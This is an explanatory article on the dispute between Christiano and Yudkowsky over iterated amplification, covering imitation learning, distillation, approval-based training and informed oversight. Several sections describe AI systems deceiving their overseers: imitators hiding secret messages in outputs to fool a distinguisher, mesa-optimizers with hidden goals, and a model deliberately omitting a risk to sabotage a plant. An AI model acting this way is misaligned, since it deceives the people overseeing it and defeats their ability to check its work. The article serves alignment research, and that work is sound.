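# Is Faithfully Imitating a Human a Superhuman Task? A Dispute about Iterated Amplification

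## How iterated amplification uses imitation of a human

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or judge. A model learns by imitating a person who works with the help of earlier versions of the model, so the behaviour it imitates improves as training goes on. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in essays in the mid-2010s and in a 2018 paper he wrote while at OpenAI. Some writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

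Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the method can get started. He objects that an exact imitator of a human would already be superhuman. Christiano replies that poor imitation is enough if it is harmless.

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a good training signal. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can label an image or score how well a car drives. But nobody can judge a plan for a city's transit system with much confidence just by looking at it, and waiting years to see how it turns out would make training too slow. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed out that in such cases developers tend to fall back on something easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model that optimises hard for reported satisfaction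 may learn to manipulate the users.

Imitation looks safer, and it is a very common way to train a model. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, noted that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures and that translation systems copy human translators. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, he described a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not carry out an elaborate plot to take over the world unless its user would. But a copy of a person also has that person's limits, which amplification is meant to overcome while still using imitation.

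### One round of the loop

Suppose the person, H, has to identify the largest risks in carrying out a hundred-page design, an example from Christiano and colleagues. H doesn't have time to absorb the whole document.

Training starts with H answering many questions small enough to answer alone. The developers then train a first model, A0, to give the same answers. This makes A0 a fast but somewhat unreliable copy of H on small questions.

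In the next step, amplification, H answers the question about risks with the help of as many copies of A0 as the job needs. H might ask one copy which components have no backup and another whether the schedule leaves time for testing. H reads their answers, perhaps asks a fresh copy a follow-up question, and then writes a final answer. H and the copies together form the amplified system, Amplify(H, A0). This system takes a lot of time and resources, but its answers should be better than those H or A0 could give alone.

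Distillation turns the slow system into a fast one. The developers collect questions and the final answers from Amplify(H, A0), then train a new model, A1, to go straight from question to answer. A1 does not have to reproduce the sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues expected that a trained model might solve a task in a totally different way from H, using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They wanted to allow this because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. However, the developers cannot tell from the training procedure alone how A1 arrives at its answers.

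H then goes back to work with copies of A1, and the developers train A2 on the results. Only the first model imitates a human working alone. Every later one imitates a system that a human leads. If H always consults two helpers and the copying is perfect, the numbers grow like this:

| Model | Source of its training answers | People it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | H alone | 1 |
| A1 | H with two copies of A0 | 3 |
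| A2 | H with two copies of A1 | 7 |
| A10 | H with two copies of A9 | 2,047 |

Evan Hubinger, then also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the limit of this process in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Hubinger wrote that with unlimited data, model size and training time, the imitating model converges on what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a massive tree of people who consult one another to answer questions.

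In its account of the work, OpenAI compared the loop to the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned to reproduce the moves that a slow search had found with the program's help. But Go has an outside standard, winning the game, while amplification relies only on H's judgment of how to split a question and combine the answers.

The 2018 paper tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written algorithm stood in for H, and the model started out answering at random, so at first the amplified system was in effect just H. To save H's time, the researchers trained a second model, H′, to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ then produced the training data, so in this version an imitator of H takes part in every round. Learning H's way of splitting questions took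 tens of thousands of examples, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions. The loop solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown. These results show that the training can be stable, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments didn't test whether people can split up messy real questions. They added that modelling a real H might require a high-quality language model.

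H spends only a short time on each question. Christiano has described a version in which H gets an hour, and Yudkowsky criticizes a version in which H gets a day. The time is short because training needs many examples, and each finished question yields only one example of a complete answer. A thousand examples would take one person under three years at a day each, but more than eighty years at a month each. With such short shifts, nobody in the system ever keeps a whole long project in mind, so everything depends on combining many small pieces of work.

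### How training scores an imitator

Imitation learning from demonstrations starts with a record of what a person did in various situations. For each situation, the model assigns a probability to each action the person might have taken, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the action they took. The usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower scores are better.

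Suppose H opens a design review by asking about backups 70% of the time and about the schedule 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these odds scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 when H asks about backups and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 when H asks about the schedule, for an average of 0.61. A model that puts 90% on backups scores better when H asks about backups (0.11) but much worse when H asks about the schedule (2.30), so its average is worse, at 0.76.

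Even the perfect model has a loss of 0.61, because H is not fully predictable. What measures the quality of the imitation is the gap between the two averages, about 0.15, and this gap is the KL divergence from H's distribution to the model's. Writing P for H's probabilities and Q for the model's,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over everything H might do. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, as they are for an exact imitator.

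When an imitator cannot match a person exactly, behavior with a low divergence from the person's may not be what anyone wants. *Against mimicry* describes a person who stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot learning from this person can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, whereas it can knock the pile over very convincingly. Christiano argued that, by many natural measures, the robot would imitate the person best by knocking the pile over every time.

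The result depends on the direction of the divergence. Averaging over what the person does, as in the formula above, makes the divergence infinite for both of the robot's options, because the robot can never produce a three-second success. Averaging over what the robot does, KL(Q‖P), makes it ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, for constant failure, but still infinite for a slow success, because the person never succeeds slowly. Yet the person wanted the slow success. Christiano thought this was a fundamental problem with the copycat, and said the most obvious response was to return to maximising some kind of score.

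### Copying the answer or rewarding it

The developers can distil in two ways. In the design example, they can train A1 to predict the list of risks that H wrote with the help of A0. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification. Or A1 can write its own list, H and the copies of A0 can grade it, and the developers can train A1 to earn higher grades. Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

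Training with rewards has advantages over imitation. People are often better at recognising a good idea than at having one, so a model trained for approval may produce arguments that H would never have found. The model also doesn't need to match H's habits, so the slow robot could be rewarded just for stacking the blocks. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it.

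Hubinger worries that approval gives the model a direct incentive to fool H. A bad idea can be convincing, and if its faults take years to appear, training will have rewarded it in the meantime. Using approval also changes the limit. HCH consists only of people, but in the approval version people alternate with models, each trained to win the approval of a person who consults an earlier model. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree. The limit is HCH again if H first decides what H would have answered and then grades the model by how close it came.

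The choice matters a great deal to the dispute, because the case for exact imitation covers only the copying method. Yudkowsky's interest in amplification rests on the thought that an exact copy of a decent person is as decent as the person, which does not follow for a model that has learned to please one. Christiano had seen the difficulty from the other side. In a companion essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he suggested that approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and that imitation suits very powerful ones, which can actually pull it off. Real systems will probably be strong in some ways and weak in others, and he worried about a system that can manipulate its user but cannot yet imitate them. (Both methods, he added, need some form of bootstrapping before they can produce very sophisticated behaviour.)

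His compromise in that essay was a game in which the person does some of the adapting. A human and an AI system each carry out the task, and a second AI system judges which result came from which. The human must always complete the task, but tries to do it as the machine might. The machine's only objective is to pass for the human. If the game works, both end up using a method that each can manage. A person teaching the slow robot, for example, would slow down. The drawback is that the machine learns only what both can do, and sometimes there is no such behavior, as with a person who can only walk and a robot that can only crawl.

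Developers should expect errors whichever method they choose. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a set of research proposals, says distillation is unlikely to be perfect and suggests falling back on the slow amplified system in selected cases.

### Why the overseer should stay ahead

Christiano hopes to show by induction that iterated amplification is safe. He calls a system benign if it is not optimising for anything its overseers would object to, even if it is incompetent. If H is benign and distillation preserves that property, then A0 is benign. If amplification also preserves it, then Amplify(H, A0) is benign, and repeating both steps extends the result to A1 and every later model. No one has proved that either step preserves the property. Christiano has also acknowledged that a small chance of failure could grow exponentially from round to round,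 in which case the argument would need a stronger form of amplification.

The induction is easier because each overseer is stronger than the model it trains. The overseer of A1 is H with many copies of A0 and plenty of time, while A1 has to answer quickly and by itself. Christiano and colleagues described the amplified system as "modestly smarter" than the model on its own at every point in training, so people never suddenly have to supervise something far beyond them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano gave an example of an overseer who has fallen behind. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and hope it is sound, or refuse and give up a large range of things the AI could usefully do.

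Hubinger found two weak points here. The overseer is always at least as strong as the system that the new model is learning to copy, but the new model may find a more compact way of doing the same work and become stronger than that system. Even a weaker model might hide something from the overseer if hiding things is easier than finding them.

A1 might contain a hidden learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimizer" in the literature, which is a process inside a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one the developers intended. A1 might write what H would write because it has picked up something like H's habits of thought. Or it might contain a process that works out what H would write, and writes it, in order to get something else later. If these two versions of A1 give the same answers to the training questions, their log loss is identical.

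### The exchange so far

Christiano's *How common is imitation?* dates from February 2016. By 2017 he and Yudkowsky were arguing about amplification publicly on Facebook. In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote up his objections at length, and the published version includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of the plan. Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky's list of difficulties but did not accept his account of Christiano's current beliefs. The paper with the toy experiments came out that October, so Yudkowsky had been working from essays and conversations.

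The argument resumed in June 2022, when both men could cite large language models as evidence. Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and Christiano (2022) responded on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) try to rebut six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause our extinction. Two of these arguments are Yudkowsky's and one is Christiano's.

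## Yudkowsky's objection that an exact imitator would already be superhuman

Iterated amplification appeals to Yudkowsky because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the write-up of his objections, he called Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, reasonably aligned, meaning that their goals are good enough for the rest of us. He would be fairly comfortable giving either of them "the keys to the universe" because he expects they would hand the keys back.

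The copy can only be as good as the person. A commenter on the post pointed out that if developers give this kind of power to people whose writings show good values, others will have a strong reason to fake such values. Still, people have long experience deciding whom to trust and almost none building trustworthy machines.

### The X-and-only-X problem

Developers usually train a model by rewarding something they can check, which Yudkowsky calls X. But they want an output that does X without also doing some harmful Y that is hard to see. Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem.

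In his example, a model writes programs to solve a Rubik's Cube. The developers can run each program on thousands of scrambled cubes, check that it solves them, and reward a low average number of turns. But a program could also use the computer's memory in a rhythm that makes the hardware emit mobile phone signals. If it still solved every cube in just as few turns, it would earn the full reward. To rule this out, the developers would have to anticipate radio signals and everything else a program could do besides solving cubes.

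Yudkowsky thinks this favours careless developers, who can turn the cube test into a reward and let training run, while careful developers have to solve new problems first. He thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to developing a safe system.

In a reply printed with the post, Christiano described the cause a little differently. He wrote that training by reward selects only for X, but is liable to produce a model that is itself optimising for Y. Another commenter suggested basing the reward on an estimate of everything people value instead of a test of one task, so that a hidden transmitter would lower the reward. That works only if the estimate is accurate even about side effects that nobody has noticed, which the commenter admitted was a huge ask.

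An exact imitator needs no such estimate. If H would never write a cube solver with a transmitter in it, neither will the imitator, so nobody has to list the possible Ys.

But the imitator has to do more than pass for H. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a method in which a second model, the distinguisher, tries to tell the imitator's outputs from the person's, and the imitator is rewarded for fooling it. Suppose the person produces photos of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photos with secret messages hidden in them. If the distinguisher can't detect the messages, the imitator still gets a perfect score. This is the original problem again, with "looks like H's work" as X.

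Arbital also discusses scoring the imitator by log loss instead, which avoids hidden messages. Suppose H ends half of all emails with "Thanks" and half with "Best". A model that used the sign-offs as a code would have to raise the probability of whichever word came next in the code. If it gave that word a 90% probability when H's was 50%, its expected log loss would rise by 0.51 per email.

But nobody can guarantee that finding a model with good probabilities takes little compute, even for tasks where producing human-like answers does. Log loss also makes it hard to tell how bad a model is in absolute terms, because a loss of 40 may just mean that people are unpredictable. By contrast, a distinguisher that can use the fact that people always solve their Sudoku puzzles will catch an imitator that can't.

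### From exact imitation to superintelligence

Yudkowsky believes that exact imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but that it is too hard to be any use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Exact imitation of a person is harder than outdoing that person.
2. An exact imitator needs all of the person's abilities in addition to its own.
3. An AI that learns exact imitation must be able to consider hypotheses as complex as a whole human brain.
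4. An AI that can do this is a superintelligence, which means it is far more capable than any human.
5. Amplification with exact imitators cannot start without this AI, so it cannot be what makes this AI safe.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. A program can beat Shusaku with any winning moves, but to imitate him so well that a scholar can't tell the difference, it has to find the moves he would have chosen, including the weak ones. Eli, a reader who posted notes on the argument, wrote that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone but few ways, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them.

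His other example is a pocket calculator. A person is much smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Alan Turing made a similar point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed what is now called the Turing test. In the test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. He was considering the objection that the test is unfair to machines, which might think very differently from people and fail for that reason. Turing's example therefore suggested that a bad imitator may still be intelligent, whereas Yudkowsky uses the same idea to suggest that a good imitator must be very intelligent.

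Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to pass a strong version of the Turing test would probably be smarter than any human on Earth. He added that the AI needs only the human abilities that a person can display before the test ends. In amplification, those are the abilities H can display in a one-day shift.

The step about hypotheses concerns which models an AI can consider when it looks for one that fits its data, since it can't learn a model outside that set. What a person writes in a day may depend on almost anything that person knows or feels, so Yudkowsky thinks the set must include systems equivalent to entire human brains. He wrote that he saw "no way that we're not talking about a superintelligence here". Later rounds require even more, because every model after A0 has to imitate a whole amplified system.

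If he is right, amplification with exact imitators has two serious problems. The first is that developers could build dangerous AI before they could build an exact imitator, and less careful projects might not wait. Yudkowsky has suggested elsewhere that the world might last only three months to two years once too many groups have dangerous AI.

The second problem is that the developers would have to start with a superintelligence they had no reason to trust. They would need to isolate it completely and have it learn only from examples they gave it. They couldn't even let it choose which questions to ask people, although that might be an efficient way for it to learn how people behave. Alternatively, they could first find a way to direct a superintelligence safely at imitation. But then they could already make a very powerful AI do what they want, and it is unclear why they would still need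 amplification.

### Settling for a weaker imitation

The developers could use a less powerful AI and accept an approximate copy of H. Yudkowsky worries that they would have to lower the copy's quality a long way before the task stopped being enormous. By then, what they were copying might not be very intelligent, might not be human, or might not be known to be good.

Yudkowsky considers the fairly modest target of imitating a set of people with an IQ of 90 who each work for one day. The imitations have to be generally intelligent and stay good even when the developers combine huge numbers of them into a strange bureaucracy. He thinks an AI that could learn to imitate these people would have to be able to think about whole systems roughly like human minds. He expects that it could do impressive engineering and slip things past its developers. But he isn't sure that the people it copies, living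 for a day each, would ever invent fire or the wheel, no matter how many of them there were.

Eli condensed the argument into a dilemma. Exact imitators of a person need an enormous amount of computing power and must already be superintelligent. Inexact imitators either aren't very intelligent or may do all kinds of unsafe things while they imitate the person.

This leaves open what happens in between. Suppose for now that a single number, D, measures how far an imitation falls short. Up to some value of D, the imitation is still reliably good and clever enough to be useful. Amplification has room to work if developers can get below that value with AI they can safely handle.

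Yudkowsky suspects there is no such room, but he estimated neither number. He wrote that it was not obvious to him how fast alignment is lost as imitation gets worse. The answer also depends on the kind of error. He would largely trust a copy of Christiano that was known to be just slightly duller, but not a copy if all he knew was that human judges couldn't tell it from a person. His case against exact imitation is therefore much more definite than his case against approximate imitation.

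### What would change Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky listed what he would need to believe before taking a practical interest in amplification. He used D for whatever degree of imperfection the scheme allows, and called a copy with that much imperfection a D-imitation. A DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of an amplified system built from D-imitations. In the loop, A0 is a D-imitation of H, and A1 is a DD-imitation because it copies a system that contains D-imitations.

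He would need to believe all of the following:

- Developers can build AI powerful enough to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations before other, unaligned AI ends the world.
- Both kinds of imitation reliably preserve the goodness of the people they copy.
- D-imitations can work together well enough to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop other projects from destroying the world. The goodness of the parts must also govern the whole, and DD-imitations must preserve all this.
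- Developers can either trust one AI of this power to imitate people faithfully, or get faithful imitations out of several powerful AIs that they mostly don't trust.

A commenter thought the imitation might not need to preserve goodness as such, and could be quite imperfect in other ways if the copies were competent assistants that accept correction and avoid catastrophes. Yudkowsky separately worries that good parts might not make a good whole, because many good people working one-day shifts could carry out a computation that none of them understands, and their goodness would then have no influence on what it does.

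In his last and most detailed condition, Yudkowsky asks why developers who can trust one powerful AI to imitate faithfully don't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. If they can't trust one, they need a way to catch unfaithful imitators by comparing them with real people. He wanted this to work with about a hundred people whom the developers had vetted, and to slow the system by a factor of perhaps 20, not a million. He calculated that an earlier idea of Christiano's, in which a million predictors compete and the developers test them against people, would need millions of days of human work. He would also consider a plan that made trustworthy use of millions of people, but he doesn't believe governments could run one.

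Christiano was stricter about speed and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the project, but he did not think needing a million people would rule it out. He saw the disagreement as almost entirely technical, and Yudkowsky also wanted to settle the technical points before arguing about governments.

### Does exact imitation require superintelligence?

A calculator can easily imitate another calculator of the same model. It gives the same answers at the same speed, though it is far less intelligent than the person who failed at the task. So the analogy shows that high general intelligence isn't enough for exact imitation, but not that exact imitation requires it.

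The person fails because human brains are bad at fast arithmetic. Yudkowsky is right that a person who learned to match the calculator would have the calculator's abilities in addition to human ones. But the human abilities would not explain why the imitation worked.

The same reasoning applies when the target is a person. A perfect simulation of H's brain would imitate H exactly and be only as intelligent as H. Running it faster or in many copies could make it very powerful, but neither is needed to match H's answers.

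The cognitive scientist Robert French reached a related conclusion in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), arguing that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had experienced the world as humans do. His interrogator asks "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations people build up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, the interrogator might ask whether a made-up word sounds more like a breakfast cereal or a disease. French thought such questions could reveal even physical differences between the candidates.

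This supports Yudkowsky's claim that imitation is a very narrow target. But French thought that only a physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of a human could imitate a human well enough to pass the test, which is why he considered it too hard and too human-centred to measure intelligence in general. Such a copy would not be superhuman. French's machine lacks a human body and a human life, and extra intelligence might or might not make up for them.

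Yudkowsky assumes that the imitator will be a different kind of mind, with its own strengths. That is a reasonable guess about AI, and such a system might need an ability no human has, such as predicting exactly which mistakes H will make. (He returned to the difficulty of predicting people in a 2023 essay.) But a system can have one superhuman ability without being generally superintelligent, as a calculator does.

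A stronger version of the argument is about the learner rather than the finished copy. The copy may be no smarter than H, but the process that found it had to search through candidates as complex as human brains. But a search can do this without being intelligent. Natural selection produced brains without understanding them, given an enormous amount of time.

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers in the network to lower the loss. A larger network contains more complex candidates, but the procedure for adjusting it stays just as simple. Yudkowsky has agreed that both natural selection and gradient descent could produce human-level thought with enough computing power. But he expects that any search powerful enough to reproduce human thought in fine detail would be too powerful for developers to treat as a neutral tool. He did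 not demonstrate this, and Christiano replied in a later discussion that he was basically always talking about gradient descent.

Getting from superintelligence to danger takes a further step. A commenter noted that some learning systems already predict stock prices better than people and don't seem to be trying to escape. On this view, an AI could become extremely good at finding hypotheses that fit its data without wanting anything.

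Issawiki's *MIRI vs Paul research agenda hypotheses* gives a chain of premises that would fill the gap. (MIRI is Yudkowsky's institute and Paul is Christiano.) The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will be good at choosing actions for their consequences. The usual ways of developing AI won't put this ability at the top level of the system, so it will arise in a subsystem. The subsystem will have a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests. Any of these premises could be false even if exact imitation is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks.

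Yudkowsky's main evidence for the premise about goals is again natural selection. In an interview that a commenter quoted, he said that people were selected for spreading their genes but ended up with hundreds of other goals instead. In the same discussion, Christiano answered that natural selection involved no effort to control what people would want. Developers can deliberately train an AI in situations where the goal they intend and other possible goals lead to different behaviour.

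If developers can build dangerous AI before they can build exact imitators, a safety plan that needs exact imitators will come too late. This is true whether or not the imitator is superintelligent or has goals of its own. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would get around the X-and-only-X problem, but he didn't think it was plausible, and he told Yudkowsky that his own approach did not rely on it.

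## Christiano's reply that poor imitation will do if it is harmless

Christiano had conceded part of Yudkowsky's objection in his early essays. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he compared his ideas with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method for learning from an expert's demonstrations. Many safety researchers had ignored imitation because they assumed it could never exceed human level. Christiano thought this wasn't quite right, since the expert can use AI systems during the demonstration. He was more worried that learning to imitate someone is "often more challenging than directly accomplishing a goal by other means".

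Yudkowsky made nearly the same point with his example of the Go master. But he inferred that a faithful imitator would have to be extremely capable, while Christiano inferred that real imitators would often be unfaithful and that developers should plan for this. Christiano didn't expect the problem to become radically harder as AI improved. He noted that researchers were already coping with it by choosing tasks their systems could manage and demonstrating them in ways the systems could copy.

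### What a bad imitator does

The block-stacking robot from *Against mimicry* shows what can go wrong. It can copy the 5% of trials in which the person knocks the pile over, but not the quick successes in the rest. Arbital lists several natural ways to score the robot as a mimic, and it does best on all of them by failing every time:

| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
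| Chance of doing what the person does in a given trial | 5% | 0% |
| KL divergence, averaged over what the robot does | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| How often an ideal judge, shown one trial, can tell whose it is | 97.5% | 100% |
| Piles stacked | none | all |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms.) The person never stacks slowly, so even one slow success in a thousand trials would make the divergence infinite.

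Michael Cohen, who later wrote *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* with Hutter, did not see why a good sequence predictor would behave like this. A sequence predictor learns from past events to assign probabilities to what comes next. Cohen imagined one that starts with many hypotheses about the person and gives more weight to those that predict well. After enough trials it would assign a probability of about 95% to a quick success, for an average log loss of 0.20. If it assigned 95% to failure instead, its loss would be 2.85. Cohen granted that an imitator could still fail as the robot does if it had too few examples or approximated ideal prediction badly. Otherwise, he thought, it would learn to do as much of what the person does as it could.

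This removes the incentive to specialise in failure, but a robot that correctly predicts a three-second stack still can't perform one. Cohen's answer fits amplification better, because there the output is text and a model can write any sentence a person can. The model is limited by how much it can work out. If H usually finds the flaw in a design after an hour's thought and a well-trained model can't find it, the model will spread its probability over flaws that sound like something H would write, so most of its answers will be plausible but wrong. If the model could find the flaw by a route H never takes, training it to predict H doesn't reward it for writing the answer down that way.

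Cohen thought that anyone who wanted the robot just to get the blocks stacked was really wishing for a more capable kind of safe AI. He agreed that if somebody finds a more capable method and can show that it is safe, it will be better than imitation.

### Giving the imitator something easier to copy

Christiano tried to repair imitation by changing the demonstrations. The simplest change is to give the person an AI assistant. The assistant handles the basic motions, the person combines them, and a second AI system learns to combine them as the person did. In the block example, the person might tell a controller which block to move and where, and the controller would move it at the robot's own speed, so every demonstration would be something the robot can do.

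The "meeting halfway" game takes this further by having the person also adapt to the machine. In Arbital's naming, Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system learning the task, and Eva is the AI system that judges which of them did the work. Hugh must always complete the task, while Arthur only tries to pass for Hugh.

In the block example, Eva would soon learn that only Hugh stacks the blocks in three seconds, and Hugh would then slow down to ten. Since Hugh never leaves the blocks in a pile on the floor, a collapse would now identify Arthur, so Arthur's best option would be to stack them slowly every time. The divergence between Hugh's and Arthur's behavior would then be zero, and Eva could only guess which of them had stacked the blocks.

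Hugh may have to find out how Eva distinguishes him from the machine. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. If Eva's rule is that anyone who collects a star is human, the machine may spend its time chasing stars and end up with very few points, although it could have scored as well as the person in other ways. The person can fix this by looking at Eva's rule, no longer collecting stars, and letting Eva learn a new rule. This is easy when the rule is a short list of weights. With a more complicated Eva, Hugh might need explanations from Eva or help from other AI systems.

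Christiano liked the game because only Hugh is trying to affect the world, while Eva and Arthur are trying to win a guessing game. Hugh would be very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise one, it can treat it as evidence that Arthur is acting. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid catastrophes.

Playing the game for every decision would take far too much of Hugh's time, so in normal use Arthur would just act. Now and then, at random or when another system suspected an error, everything would pause before Arthur's action took effect. Hugh would choose an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess which was which. Arthur would lose a point if Eva guessed right and gain one if she guessed wrong. Arthur would choose every action as if such a check were about to happen.

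The game can only teach what Christiano called the intersection of Hugh and Arthur, meaning tasks that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. He accepted that this might be much weaker than either of them alone and that repeated amplification would have to make up the difference. Cohen thought it sounded like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. That seems too harsh for a task like stacking blocks, where Arthur can succeed by copying a slowed-down demonstration but not by copying the original. But slowing down won't help if Hugh's good answers depend on an insight that Arthur has no way of reaching.

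Imitation is also easier if the system copies less of the person. In a later discussion, Christiano said he was relatively optimistic about learning enough from people if the system could keep breaking questions down until they were very simple. The model of H would then only need to copy H's answers to those simple questions, and it might learn them exactly. Yudkowsky's argument that an imitator must consider whole human brains would be weaker here, because H's answer to a simple question depends on much less of H than a day's work does. Christiano also considered leaving the human out and starting from some explicit, simple core of reasoning.

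This approach relies heavily on how questions are split. It also helps only with the first model, because every later model has to imitate a large system whose answers are far from simple. A commenter who described this version of the plan pointed out that the usual problems of inexact imitation return at those later steps.

### Mistakes without harmful optimisation

In the 2018 exchange, Christiano fully agreed that imitating a human exactly is a stronger requirement than surpassing one in ability, which is why his plan did not rely on exact imitation. He proposed instead to start with weak systems that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them into more capable systems without introducing such optimisation, and repeat.

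Yudkowsky had objected that a system of good parts needn't be good. Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thought that particular optimisation pressures make a system misaligned, and that the job is to keep those pressures out. The imitators could then "mess up all over the place". He wanted to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment".

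Suppose A0 leaves the lack of a backup generator off its list of risks. It might have misread the wiring diagram, or it might have understood the diagram and omitted the risk so that the plant would fail. The list is the same in both cases, and it is a bad imitation of H. Christiano calls the misreading a benign failure and the sabotage a malign one.

Benign failures, like human incompetence, can still be disastrous when the stakes are high. But they don't consistently work against what people want, and Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule them out completely. He thought it might be possible to rule out malign failures, in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

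He admitted that the distinction between them is not always clear. Suppose a system guesses what a person wants and then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies that guess. If the guess is even slightly wrong, the system will look for strategies that exploit the error. Christiano hoped to avoid this by training systems to be corrigible, which roughly means that they accept correction and help people stay in control, rather than to maximise a guess about what people value. He called this hope highly speculative.

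A commenter on another post suspected that the first assistant would still need something close to "uploading", or copying a human mind into a computer. If developers could do that, a trusted team of uploads could deal with dangerous AI alone, and the later rounds of amplification would hardly matter. Christiano answered that the first assistant would not need anything like uploading. Developers could train it by reinforcement learning, perhaps combined with imitation, and it would probably be better than people at some things and worse at others. It would try to help H get what H wants without containing most of H's values.

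The commenter then asked whether a complicated plan would get stuck if every question about values had to go to the one living person at the top. This is a fair worry, but it is about usefulness and no longer about the difficulty of copying a mind. Christiano also conceded that anyone who thinks distillation preserves alignment only when the copy is exact should conclude that the scheme "will never get off the ground".

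The reply therefore depends on being able to distinguish a model that makes harmless mistakes from one that deliberately causes harm. Christiano plans to do this through informed oversight, to judge what a model does, and reliability, to make sure it never does anything terrible. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, Ziegler credited Christiano with dividing the whole alignment problem in this way.

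### Informed oversight

In informed oversight, a stronger overseer judges a weaker model's output and can see how the model produced it. Christiano has described the aim as getting all the information the model has about how good a proposed action is. For instance, when A1 proposes a list of risks, a second model that shares A1's weights could explain how A1 arrived at it. The overseer studies the explanation for much longer than A1 took to produce the list, and gives A1 a lower score if the list serves some purpose other than the one H asked for.

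*New paper* (2016), which announced a research agenda from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had listed informed oversight and robust imitation of humans as open problems.

An overseer that is smarter than a system may still be unable to judge the system's work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a weak system that solves a Sudoku puzzle and shows the overseer only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if the puzzle has many solutions, most of the ones the overseer finds won't match the part it was shown. So it can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution.

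The Sudoku case is easy to repair, because the weak system can show the rest of its working. Messages hidden in cat pictures are harder to handle. The weak system can prove that a picture contains a message by revealing how to read it, but there may be no short proof that a picture contains none. A similar problem arises with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The weak system can put a string it has chosen through such a function, and even a far smarter overseer can't tell the result from random noise.

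If the overseer can see the weak system's thoughts as well as its output, it can use everything the weak system used. But the overseer then has to understand how the weak system thinks, and Arbital would have preferred a solution that assumes less.

Yudkowsky raised a more basic problem about trust. Developers might train an imitator against a distinguisher, a classifier like Eva in Christiano's game. As far as Yudkowsky could tell, the distinguisher would have to be at least as smart as the imitator, and the developers would have to trust it. If all they have is a collection of superintelligences they don't trust, finding one to act as judge is no easier than their original problem. He also thought the scheme would fail for imperfect imitations. A distinguisher that only looks for differences from H will reject A0 for misreading a diagram just as it will for sabotage.

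Christiano does not have to pick a judge from among untrusted machines. A1's overseer is H with copies of A0, and A0 has already been through the same process under H alone, so trust can pass from one round to the next. The overseer also looks for harmful optimisation, not for every departure from H's behaviour, so a clumsy imitator can pass. This is a real answer to Yudkowsky's point about the distinguisher, but it makes the early rounds very important, because if H misses a problem in A0, A0 will still help to judge A1.

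Some participants in a related discussion disagreed about how much a good judge could do. One argued that a judge who can see inside the imitator should be able to notice a harmful plan, because noticing it is no harder than thinking of it. Another doubted that anyone would have such an ideal judge in time, and preferred to ask what would happen with the systems people were likely to build in the coming decades. Hubinger's point that hiding something can be easier than finding it also counts against the first participant's argument.

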